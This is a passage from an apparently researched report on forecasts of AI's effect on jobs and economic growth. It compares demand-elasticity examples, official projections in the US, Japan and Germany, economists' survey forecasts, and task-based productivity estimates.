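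| Elasticity of demand | Accounts handled | Bookkeepers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed output) | 100,000 | 800 | −20% |
| 0.5 | 111,800 | 894 | −11% |
| 1 | 125,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 139,800 | 1,118 | +12% |

If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, clients buy more bookkeeping, but not enough to keep every bookkeeper employed. If it is 1.5, small firms that used to do their own accounts hire a bookkeeper, and the number of bookkeepers grows even though each account takes less work.

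The elasticity above which employment grows is one only if the price falls by the full 20 percent. If the AI system is expensive, or the bookkeeping firms keep part of the saving as profit, the price might fall by only 10 percent. An elasticity of 1.5 would then lead to a 6 percent loss of jobs, and employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.1.

This calculation covers only one occupation. Clients who spend less on bookkeeping can spend more on other things, and the firms that sell those things may hire more people. So total employment may not fall even if bookkeepers lose their jobs, although the new jobs may be in other places and require other skills.

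### AI workers in a simulated labor market

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) tests how much the fixed-output assumption matters by simulating a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The market has 300 people and 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. They add positions when they expect another worker to bring in more than the worker costs, and they replace a person with AI when the wages saved over 12 periods exceed the cost of dismissal.

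When Fofanah kept the number of positions fixed, AI raised the unemployment rate by 23.7 percentage points. When firms could add positions, AI workers costing 70 percent of the human wage raised it by 4.1 points. The 4.1-point figure assumes an elasticity of demand of 2. The table shows how the results change with other values.

| Elasticity of demand | Positions without AI | Positions with AI | Rise in unemployment (points) |
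|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 245 | 291 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 312 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 263 | 349 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 277 | 367 | 0.3 |

Higher demand elasticity protects workers because firms create more jobs when a slightly lower price lets them sell much more. But in Fofanah's market, unemployment rises even at elasticities that added jobs in the bookkeeping example, because an AI worker fills a whole position and can fill the new positions too. In the bookkeeping example, every extra account still needs some human work.

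Cheaper AI also caused less unemployment. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because firms expanded less and still filled many openings with AI. When AI cost 70 percent of a person's wage, firms dismissed about 22 people per run, and most of them found work again.

The results depend heavily on how Fofanah set up the competition for jobs. The supply of AI applicants is practically unlimited, and each can apply to five firms per period, while a person applies to about one. But limiting each AI to one application barely changed the result when AI cost as much as a person. Wages are fixed, so people cannot compete by accepting less. Unemployment in the model is about 32 percent after AI arrives, far above the rate in almost any rich country.

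Fofanah says that the simulation shows a mechanism and does not provide estimates for real markets. It also cannot represent products with an elasticity below one, because a firm in the model would always earn more by selling less of them.

### AI and the gaps left by aging

Some people expect AI to do the work that retiring generations leave behind. Yango's model gives one reason aging and AI might complement each other. People who expect to live longer save more for retirement, which makes money for investment cheaper. AI increases demand for that money because firms want to buy more software and computers. In the model, AI also raises wages unless it can replace labor much more easily than most estimates suggest.

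The model has only one kind of worker, however, so it cannot show whether AI would do the particular jobs that retirees leave. It also describes a closed economy, in which people cannot invest their retirement savings abroad.

Whether AI makes up for a shortage of workers in an aging country also depends on how much output grows. As in the bookkeeping example, AI reduces the need for workers most when output stays fixed. If output grows enough to keep everyone employed, employers need as many workers as before, but the country has fewer of them.

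Projections for Germany suggest that AI could raise output without reducing the total number of workers employers want. Mönnig, Zika and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a model in which firms set prices partly according to their costs and customers respond by buying more or less. They projected that Germany would have about 100,000 fewer jobs after five years than in a scenario without faster AI adoption. After 15 years, AI would have eliminated about 800,000 jobs and created about 800,000 others, so total employment would be almost unchanged, but output would be considerably higher.

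Japan's economy ministry expects AI to help more. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (経済産業省, 2026), in *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について*, projects that the number of people in work will fall from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million in 2040. It expects no large overall shortage, because AI, robots and better-trained workers would save the labor of about 2 million people. The projection by type of work looks very different:

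| Type of work, 2040 | Workers needed (millions) | Workers available (millions) | Difference (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 10.4 | 14.8 | +4.4 |
| Professional and technical | 18.7 | 16.9 | −1.8 |
| Factory, construction, service and other field work | 32.8 | 30.2 | −2.6 |

The surplus and the two shortages almost cancel out, so Japan would avoid a shortage only if millions of people who would otherwise be clerks became engineers, builders or factory workers. Many would also have to move, because the ministry projects 1.9 million more workers than jobs in greater Tokyo, but shortages of about 500,000 in the northeastern region of Tohoku and 400,000 in Hokkaido.

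The clerical surplus in the ministry's projection comes from AI. The ministry estimates that without generative AI, employers would need 15.3 million clerks, slightly more than the number available. If AI improves faster than the main projection assumes, they would need only 6.8 million, and the surplus would reach 8 million. For certain health care workers, AI and robots would reduce the number needed only from 620,000 to 610,000 in the main projection, and to 520,000 with faster progress.

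The ministry's method is still a gap forecast, applied to each occupation. It extends past trends to project how many people will enter each kind of work, so the clerical surplus partly reflects an assumption that students will keep preparing for office jobs. The total also depends on an ambitious investment target. The Recruit Works Institute, a Japanese research group, projects a shortage of 11 million workers in the same year, even though it assumes no significant economic growth.

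### Whether robots can do the vacant jobs

The answer depends more on robots than on chatbots. *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計* (Fukao 深尾, 2025) describes the research behind the Japanese projection. Fukao's team asked scientists and engineers what level AI and robots would reach in 53 skills, abilities and features of work, and received 13 valid answers. The team then calculated an index for each occupation, from 0 to 1, that rises as machines reach the levels the job requires.

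| Occupation | 2024 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building cleaners | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Security guards | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Truck drivers | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Nursing assistants | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

If these ratings are right, machines could do most of the work in several occupations that aging countries struggle to fill. But the ratings come from very few experts, and even the 2040 rating for university professors is 0.72, so they are better read as an upper limit than as a forecast of jobs lost.

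Fukao also expects firms to adopt the technology slowly. He assumes that they introduce it eight years after it first becomes profitable for a company of 500 people, and that small workplaces take longer. Only 15 percent of Japan's care workers are in workplaces with at least 100 staff, compared with 51 percent in medicine. Care work would therefore automate much later than medicine, although the main occupations in both have similar index values.

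Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, expects AI to help least in construction, health care and government, the US sectors where workers are scarcest. It projects that the US labor force will shrink by 5.9 million between 2025 and 2032, mainly because of retirement. In its scenario where AI mostly replaces workers, unemployment reaches 12 percent across information, finance and business services by 2032, but only 4.2 percent in construction and 4.9 percent in education and health.

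Office workers who lose their jobs could not easily move into those fields. Hiring Lab found that 68 percent of nurses came from another nursing job and that 72 percent of those who left a nursing job stayed in nursing. In Hiring Lab's more optimistic scenario, AI offsets only about 11 percent of the jobs lost to demographic change. These projections assume that robots will do little physical work, whereas the experts Fukao's team consulted expect robots to do a great deal. Hiring Lab also assumes net migration of 410,000 people a year, so the shortages would be larger if migration stayed below zero.

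Aging could still make displacement less painful, because an employer that needs fewer people can stop replacing those who retire. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* suggests that AI may cause less job loss in Japan than elsewhere, partly because of its chronic labor shortages. But Hiring Lab expects AI to replace the most workers in office industries, while the industries where it expects annual retirement rates above 3 percent are education and health, manufacturing and government. If 2 percent of a bank's staff retire each year and AI reduces the number it needs by 20 percent within five years, retirements would cover only about half of the cut.

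## What forecasts of AI job loss include and leave out

Forecasters of AI's effect on jobs predict four quantities: exposure, displacement, unemployment and labor force participation. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks, even if the worker soon finds another job.

Forecasts of the same event can give very different numbers. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and AI could do a quarter of the work in 60 of their jobs, which equals the work of 15 people. Prices fall and customers buy more, so employers cut only ten jobs. Six of the ten workers find other work, two are still looking and two have given up. Forecasters could correctly report that AI exposes 60 percent of workers, displaces 10 percent, raises unemployment by about 2 percentage points, or shrinks the labor force by 2 percent. They can estimate exposure without assuming anything about how people adjust, but any forecast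 of unemployment or participation depends on such assumptions, even if the forecaster never states them.

### What machines could do

In the best-known forecast, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could fully take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations from nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. They counted occupations above 70 percent as high risk.

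In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations that computers could take over, perhaps in a decade or two. They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and they said they had not accounted for future wages, the price of equipment, labor shortages or regulation. Many readers still took the 47 percent as a forecast of job loss, much as newspapers had reported NSF's projected shortfall of degrees as a shortage of scientists.

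Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" did badly as a forecast of job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that US employment grew 13 percent between 2014 and 2024. The number of accountants and auditors, whose jobs Frey and Osborne gave a 94 percent probability of automation, rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024. These figures do not refute the paper's claim about which jobs computers could do, because firms may still give people work that computers are able to do. This also makes the claim hard to test.

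A stronger objection is that people in the same occupation do different things. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of individual workers' tasks in 21 rich countries to estimate that only 9 percent of jobs were highly automatable. Many workers in "high-risk" occupations also dealt with clients or solved problems that computers could not solve.

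In March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, economists at Goldman Sachs also analyzed tasks and estimated that generative AI could automate about a quarter of American work, and the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. They assumed that AI would replace workers if at least half of their tasks were exposed, and help those with a smaller but significant share. On that basis, AI would replace about 7 percent of US workers, help 63 percent and leave 30 percent largely unaffected. These results depend on the cutoff the analyst chooses, as Blinder's count of offshorable jobs did. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, but expected AI to help the workers in about half of them.

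### From displacement to unemployment

Goldman's economists assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs. In 2025 they again expected AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of workers if firms adopted it widely, but to raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point during the transition. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer:

extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced each year × years they need to find a new job

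| Workers displaced | Period | Time to find a new job | Extra unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 10 years | 9 months | 0.5 |
| 6.5% | 10 years | 2 years | 1.3 |
| 6.5% | 3 years | 9 months | 1.6 |
| 6.5% | 3 years | 2 years | 4.3 |
| 15% | 5 years | 2 years | 6.0 |

Displacement is the same in the first four rows, but unemployment rises nearly nine times as much in the fourth as in the first. A forecast can therefore combine large displacement with a small rise in unemployment if the change is slow and people find new jobs quickly.

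In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. That would mean roughly 17 to 34 million unemployed people, compared with about 7 million at the time.

Amodei gave his warning in an interview and did not present a calculation. He did consider growth in demand, because he described a possible future in which the economy grows 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job. He evidently thinks that higher output might not bring enough jobs back. Because he gave no method, readers cannot check whether he accounted for the other ways the labor market could adjust.

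Under the formula, unemployment would rise from 4 to 10 percent, his lower figure, within five years if AI displaced about 15 percent of workers and each took two years to find a new job. If each took nine months, AI would have to displace about 40 percent. His warning is therefore much more plausible if displaced office workers have few other jobs to go to. The five years end in 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

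### What employers plan

For its 2025 *Future of Jobs Report*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,000 employers, with over 14 million workers in 55 economies, what they expected (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025, *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*). The Forum combined their answers with employment data to estimate how many jobs employers would create and eliminate by 2030.

The 2025 totals cover every trend the employers expected, including aging and the move to cleaner energy. The Forum attributed only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and information processing. Its earlier editions show how unstable such forecasts are:

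| Edition | Target year | Jobs created (millions) | Jobs lost (millions) | Net change (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 2.0 | 7.1 | −5.1 |
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 | 75 | +58 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 | 85 | +12 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 | 83 | −14 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 | 92 | +78 |

The editions cover different countries and trends, so their totals are not strictly comparable, but the forecast net change switched between loss and gain three times in nine years. Like the old shortage forecasts, the net change is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. In the 2020 edition, a 14 percent overestimate of job creation would have been enough to turn a loss into the reported gain.

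Employers' answers do reflect some adjustment. In the 2025 survey, 41 percent planned to cut staff where AI could automate their tasks, while 77 percent planned to train existing staff to work with AI. Employers know their own plans for pay and hiring, but they cannot easily predict when workers will retire or how many jobs will appear at firms that do not exist yet.

### The official projections

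The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes a balanced labor market, so it cannot project mass unemployment from AI. It projects that employment will grow by 5.9 million, or 3.5 percent, from 2025 to 2035, after growing 10.9 percent in the previous decade. That slowdown is not a forecast of AI job loss, because projected employment follows the projected labor force.

The bureau also assumes that productivity and technology will advance about as they have in the past. It explains that if AI made productivity grow faster by the same amount in every industry, projected output would be higher but projected employment would not change. For example, if output per worker grew 3 percent a year for ten years instead of 1.7 percent, GDP would be about 13.5 percent larger in 2035, but the bureau would still project 176.2 million jobs. In effect, it would assume that customers bought everything the more productive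 workers made.

AI could reduce employment in one industry and raise it in another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could represent this in its model, but it says it has no data to base such differences on. It does adjust its projections for particular occupations where it finds convincing evidence. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026) lists computing, media, law, business, sales and office work as the areas with most of the changes. In August 2026, BLS also began publishing categories of AI exposure, separately from its job projections.

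Some adjustments for AI add jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects AI to increase demand for electricity, data centers and technical staff. It projects growth of 25.1 percent in computing infrastructure and related services and 34.6 percent in employment of data scientists. It also projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs over ten years, the most of any group but only 4.0 percent of the group's employment. A year earlier, BLS had projected almost the same loss, 761,900 jobs. Between the two projections, the expected decline in sales jobs shrank from 2.0 to 1.4 percent.

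BLS treats retirement as a trend in its projections. In the previous edition, it expected overall labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2024 to 61.1 percent in 2034, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab. But it expected the rate to rise from 27.1 to 29.6 percent among people aged 65 to 74 and from 8.6 to 10.2 percent among those 75 and over. BLS has overestimated the number of older workers before, and it could do so again if AI pushes more of them out of work, as Sanzenbacher's early evidence suggests.

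BLS warns that its projection methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has historically. The projections are useful for comparing occupations under ordinary technological change, but the small job losses in them are not evidence that AI's effect will be small.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed forecasts of AI's effect on American work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" (27 people working at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. On average, participants spent about eight hours on the survey.

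Each participant first made forecasts that reflected everything they expected, then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
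- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can complete years of research in months or days.

Every scenario required AI to match people on cost and reliability, but participants had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent probability, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent.

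The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. "Expected" means the forecast across all scenarios, and the GDP figures are average annual growth over the preceding five years.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | GDP growth, expected | GDP growth, rapid | Participation, expected | Participation, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
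| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 18.1% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

For 2030, all groups expected GDP growth of about 2.5 percent, close to the recent rate of 2.4 percent, and between 3.3 and 3.7 percent under rapid AI progress. The economists' 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. By 2050, rapid progress would make the economy about 25 percent larger than expected, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. No group's median was close to the 30 percent annual growth that some writers on AI consider possible.

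### Ten million lost jobs

Labor force participation was about 62 percent in February 2026, so the economists' rapid scenario implies a fall of 7 points by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, to AI. They used the slow scenario to represent a world without much AI displacement. In that scenario, the median economist expected participation of 59.2 percent in 2050, a fall of 2.8 points. The remaining 4.2 points are 60 percent of the whole fall, and 4.2 percent of 270 million adults is about 11 million people. Karger and colleagues rounded down because the method is imprecise.

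These people would be neither working nor looking for work. That is not the same as losing a job, because some might stop working by choice. One economist wrote that AI could displace a great deal of labor and also make people rich enough to prefer leisure.

The baseline is also open to question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, cites CBO's projection that participation will be about 62.2 percent in 2050. The economists' slow scenario is 3 points lower, a difference of about 8 million people. Lower immigration explains little of this. Having 10 million fewer adult migrants, two-thirds of whom would have been in the labor force, would lower overall participation by less than 0.2 points. The economists must either expect a much larger effect from aging than CBO does, or expect AI to push people out of work even when it progresses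 slowly. In the second case, the estimate of 10 million for AI's effect is too low.

Unemployment barely changes in the same forecasts. The median economist expected a rate of 5 percent in the slow scenario and 6 percent in the rapid one, in both 2030 and 2050. Much of the apparent gap between these rates and Amodei's 10 to 20 percent depends on whether people who lose their jobs keep looking for work.

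Some people leave the labor force in the rapid scenario but would have stayed in the slow one. If they kept looking for work instead, unemployment in the rapid scenario would be about 9.4 percent in 2030 and 12.7 percent in 2050. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. Economists who assume rapid progress therefore forecast a loss of work close to the bottom of Amodei's range in 2030 and within it by 2050. They differ from him mainly in thinking such progress is unlikely.

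### The reasons they gave

Participants' written explanations of their forecasts show which labor market adjustments they considered. In forecasting labor force participation, economists mostly weighed the workers AI would replace against those who would move into other occupations, including new ones. Many participants expected new jobs to make up for the early losses, particularly if AI progress was slow or moderate. Economists mentioned more often than other groups that some people would stop looking for work because their skills had become obsolete.

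Some participants expected older people and women to work more, partly because AI would make work more flexible, but others expected retirements in an aging population to outweigh this. A few thought that much longer lives could make today's retirement ages unaffordable. Participants also cited lower immigration as a reason for lower labor force participation and slower GDP growth.

Falling wages and offshoring are not among the main reasons that Karger and colleagues report. The economists' other forecasts also do not suggest that they expected pay cuts to save jobs. They expected workers to receive 45 percent of national output in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 50 percent in their overall forecast. But output would be a quarter larger and fewer people would be working, so average pay per worker would be about 20 percent higher. Median household income would be only about 7 percent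 higher ($100,000 instead of $93,175), which suggests that much of the gain would go to people who were already well paid or owned capital.

Economists most often attributed their modest GDP forecasts to slow adoption of AI, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of chips and power, trade wars and aging populations. These factors would delay job losses as well as growth.

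Participants also estimated the effects of policies, including up to $25,000 a year in retraining for displaced workers. Economists expected this to raise labor force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point under rapid progress, nearly half of the 2.2-point difference between the slow and rapid scenarios. Of six proposals, they supported this one most, with 71.8 percent in favor, but gave it a 10 percent chance of becoming policy by the end of 2026.

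### Disagreement about AI or about economics

People who disagree about AI's effect on jobs may disagree about AI itself or about how an economy responds to it. Two economists disagree about AI if they expect the same labor force participation under rapid progress, but one thinks rapid progress is much more likely. They disagree about economics if they agree on those odds, but one expects 60 percent participation under rapid progress and the other expects 50 percent. Cunningham (2025) argued that most of the dispute was about AI.

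Karger and colleagues found that almost all of the spread in economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 came from uncertainty and disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario. Economists' own uncertainty about the outcome of a scenario accounted for 56.7 percent of the spread, and differences between economists about that outcome accounted for 39.7 percent. Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would occur accounted for 3.5 percent, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.2 percent. The results for GDP and unemployment followed the same pattern.

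Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement about which of the two was more likely counts as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little, because the median economist's forecasts of participation in 2050 differed by only 2.2 points between the two scenarios, while economists' forecasts within the combined category had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Participants may also have interpreted "rapid" progress differently, although the researchers found the participants' written explanations broadly consistent on this.

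A second survey supports the result. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey, included a shorter version of the questions. The median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main study, but expected the same GDP growth for 2030 and slightly higher labor force participation in 2050.

The sample of economists was imperfect. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only two of the 69 economists in the final sample belonged to their category of well-known economists. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts toward the past. Still, the economists' disagreement means that better evidence about AI's abilities will not settle the argument over jobs without better evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI and whether displaced workers find other work.

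### The forecasts and the adjustment channels

The table shows how each forecast treats the adjustment channels. "No role" means the headline number is calculated without the channel, even if the forecasters discuss it elsewhere.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Wages | Retirement | Training and choice of occupation | Migration and offshoring | Demand and productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
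| Frey and Osborne (2013) | Jobs that computers could do in a decade or two | No role, as they state | No role | No role | No role | No role |
| Goldman Sachs (2023, 2025) | Exposure, displacement and unemployment | No role | No role | Assumed: most displaced workers find other jobs | No role | Assumed: output grows and new work appears |
| Amodei (2025) | Unemployment by 2030 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Rapid growth possible, but without enough jobs |
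| World Economic Forum (2025) | Jobs created and lost by 2030 | Employers' plans | Employers' view of aging | Employers' plans | Employers' plans | Employers' expectations |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs in 2035 | Affect estimated hours, but do not draw in workers | Past trends toward later retirement | Assumed: workers fill the jobs | Immigration fixed in advance, offshoring in past trends | Full employment assumed, productivity near its past trend |
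| Economists in Karger and colleagues | GDP, unemployment and participation to 2050 | Not a main reason | Cited in both directions | Cited, including new occupations | Lower immigration cited, offshoring not a main reason | Cited, especially slow adoption |

None of these forecasts models all five channels. The economists in the survey considered most of the channels but weighed them by judgment, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed to the final number.

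### Which way the omissions push

Leaving out a channel does not always make a forecast too pessimistic. The next table adds the channels one at a time to a simple example that starts with a labor force of 170 million, 4 percent unemployment, and AI that can do 10 percent of the work.

| Assumption added | Fall in employment (millions) | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing adjusts | 16.3 | 13.6% |
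| Lower wages and new demand save half of the jobs | 8.2 | 8.8% |
| A third of the people still displaced retire or stop looking | 8.2 | 7.3% |
| Lower immigration removes 2 million workers, and 1.5 million jobs that their spending supported | 9.7 | 7.1% |

Flexible wages and new demand both reduce job loss, so a forecast that leaves them out overstates how many people will be out of work. The overstatement is smaller if employers avoid cutting pay or if AI also fills the new jobs.

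Early retirement keeps job loss out of the unemployment rate, so a forecaster who ignores early retirement may overestimate unemployment and still be right about employment. Critics who look only at that rate could then wrongly conclude that AI displaced few people.

Lower immigration reduces employment even without AI. If 60 percent of immigrants worked, 100,000 fewer immigrants a year for ten years would mean about 600,000 fewer workers and, under the BLS method, the same number of fewer projected jobs. That is a tenth of the job growth BLS expects by 2035. Anyone who tests a forecast of AI job loss by counting jobs has to subtract the jobs lost to lower immigration first.

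## What forecasts of AI-driven growth assume about workers

Forecasters of AI's effect on growth usually report one number, such as the percentage by which AI will raise GDP. That number depends on how many people keep working, but many forecasters do not state how many they assume will.

### Growth accounting

Economists divide growth into its sources with a formula called growth accounting:

output growth = productivity growth + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labor's share × labor growth)

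Labor's share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States. The other 40 percent goes to the owners of capital. Productivity growth here means growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that doesn't come from added capital or labor. If TFP grows 0.9 percent a year, capital 2 percent and labor 0.5 percent, output grows by 0.9 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 0.5), or 2.0 percent.

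In the identity behind Freeman's reconstruction of the shortage forecasts, one percentage point less labor growth lowers GDP growth by a full point, because output per worker stays fixed. In growth accounting, the same slowdown lowers GDP growth by only 0.6 points, because fewer workers share the same equipment and each produces more. Over decades, though, the loss would approach the full point, because investors would build fewer offices and machines for a smaller workforce.

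TFP also differs from labor productivity, which rises whenever workers get more equipment. An AI system that adds 0.6 points to TFP growth would add about 1 point to labor productivity growth once firms had invested in response. Some published estimates use TFP and others use labor productivity, so they can look further apart than they are.

Forecasters make an assumption about workers when they convert productivity gains into GDP. If they estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by 1 percent and then report that GDP will be 1 percent higher, they have assumed that AI changes neither the amount of capital nor the number of people at work.

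### The task-based estimates

Most of the modest growth forecasts use a formula from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025:

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × saving in labor costs × labor's share of the cost of those tasks

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each earn $60,000 a year and together produce $10 million. AI becomes able to do the work of ten of them for $40,000 per worker. This saves a third of the labor cost on 10 percent of tasks, and labor's share of output is 60 percent, so the gain is 2 percent of output, or $200,000 a year.

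The formula calculates this gain by subtracting the $400,000 cost of AI from the $600,000 value of the ten workers' time. The economy gains the $200,000 only if all ten find other work worth as much as their old jobs.

Acemoglu estimated a gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs:

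| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain a year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The gap arises because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for each input, and the differences multiply. Karger and colleagues put the full range of Aghion and Bunel's estimates at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks are profitable to automate.

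Economists at the OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth. In 2025 they estimated that it would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. Much of the apparent increase comes from the change in measure, since 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth would become roughly 0.4 to 1.0 points of labor productivity growth once capital adjusted.

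In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), which projected that AI would raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Arnon estimated that 40 percent of GDP was exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share, although both used the same ratings of what AI could do. Arnon's share was larger because he counted any task if AI could do at least 50 percent of it, while Acemoglu required at least 90 percent.

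Arnon also assumed that firms would adopt AI gradually, as they had personal computers and cloud computing. AI's contribution to annual growth therefore rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades. He estimates that AI eventually affects about 15 percent of GDP and saves 40 percent of labor costs there. With a labor share of 0.6, these figures imply a gain of 3.6 percent, close to his figure for 2075.

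Arnon assumes that AI leaves employment unchanged when he gives the same percentage for TFP and GDP. Yet he found that employment in jobs AI could do entirely was 0.75 percent lower than in 2021, and that job growth had stalled in other highly exposed occupations. His formula has no term for these changes in employment. He lists changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and AI's effect on innovation as limitations, but not workers who fail to find new jobs.

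Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Arnon all relied on ratings of what AI could do around the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. AI can now do much more, so their estimates of the share of tasks exposed to AI are probably too low. The MIT Stone Center's comparison, updated in November 2026, still gives the 2024 figures for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel. But AI's effect on measured productivity has been small so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), attributes the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

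### A growth forecast with unemployment

The most important new estimate of 2026 includes displaced workers explicitly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model for Anthropic's research institute in which AI takes over some cognitive work and the people who did it have to look for jobs in other occupations. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main results for 2030:

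| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cognitive workers fall from 62.2 to 48.7 percent of the workforce. Of that 13.5-point drop, 5.2 points are people who have moved to other work, such as nursing or electrical work, and 8.3 are people still between jobs. These two groups account for everyone displaced, so nobody in the scenario retires early or stops looking for work.

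By a rough growth-accounting estimate, losing 8.3 percent of workers to unemployment lowers output by about 5 percent at a labor share of 0.6. The cheaper tasks alone raise TFP by 13.4 percent, so extra capital and faster innovation have to raise output by another 23 percent or so to reach the total gain of 32 percent. The GDP figure already includes the displaced workers' lost output, which is much smaller than the other effects.

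Their lost pay matters more. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent in this scenario while GDP rises by about a third, so total labor income hardly changes. Tabarrok (2026) uses the result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* to argue that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income. That holds for the total, but 8.3 percent fewer people would be earning it. Average pay per person in work would be about 9 percent higher than without AI, while cognitive workers' pay would fall.

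The model leaves out robots, according to Yicai. That makes it easier for office workers in the model to find physical jobs, and could make the extreme scenario too optimistic about displaced workers. The model also leaves out recessions, government responses and the demand created by building data centers. Leaving out that demand could make the scenario too pessimistic.

### When AI becomes the labor supply

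Some economists have modeled what would happen if AI could do nearly all the work people do. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2021) surveys such models, including what they imply for wages and labor's share of income. Growth can become far faster in these models because the number of workers no longer limits it.

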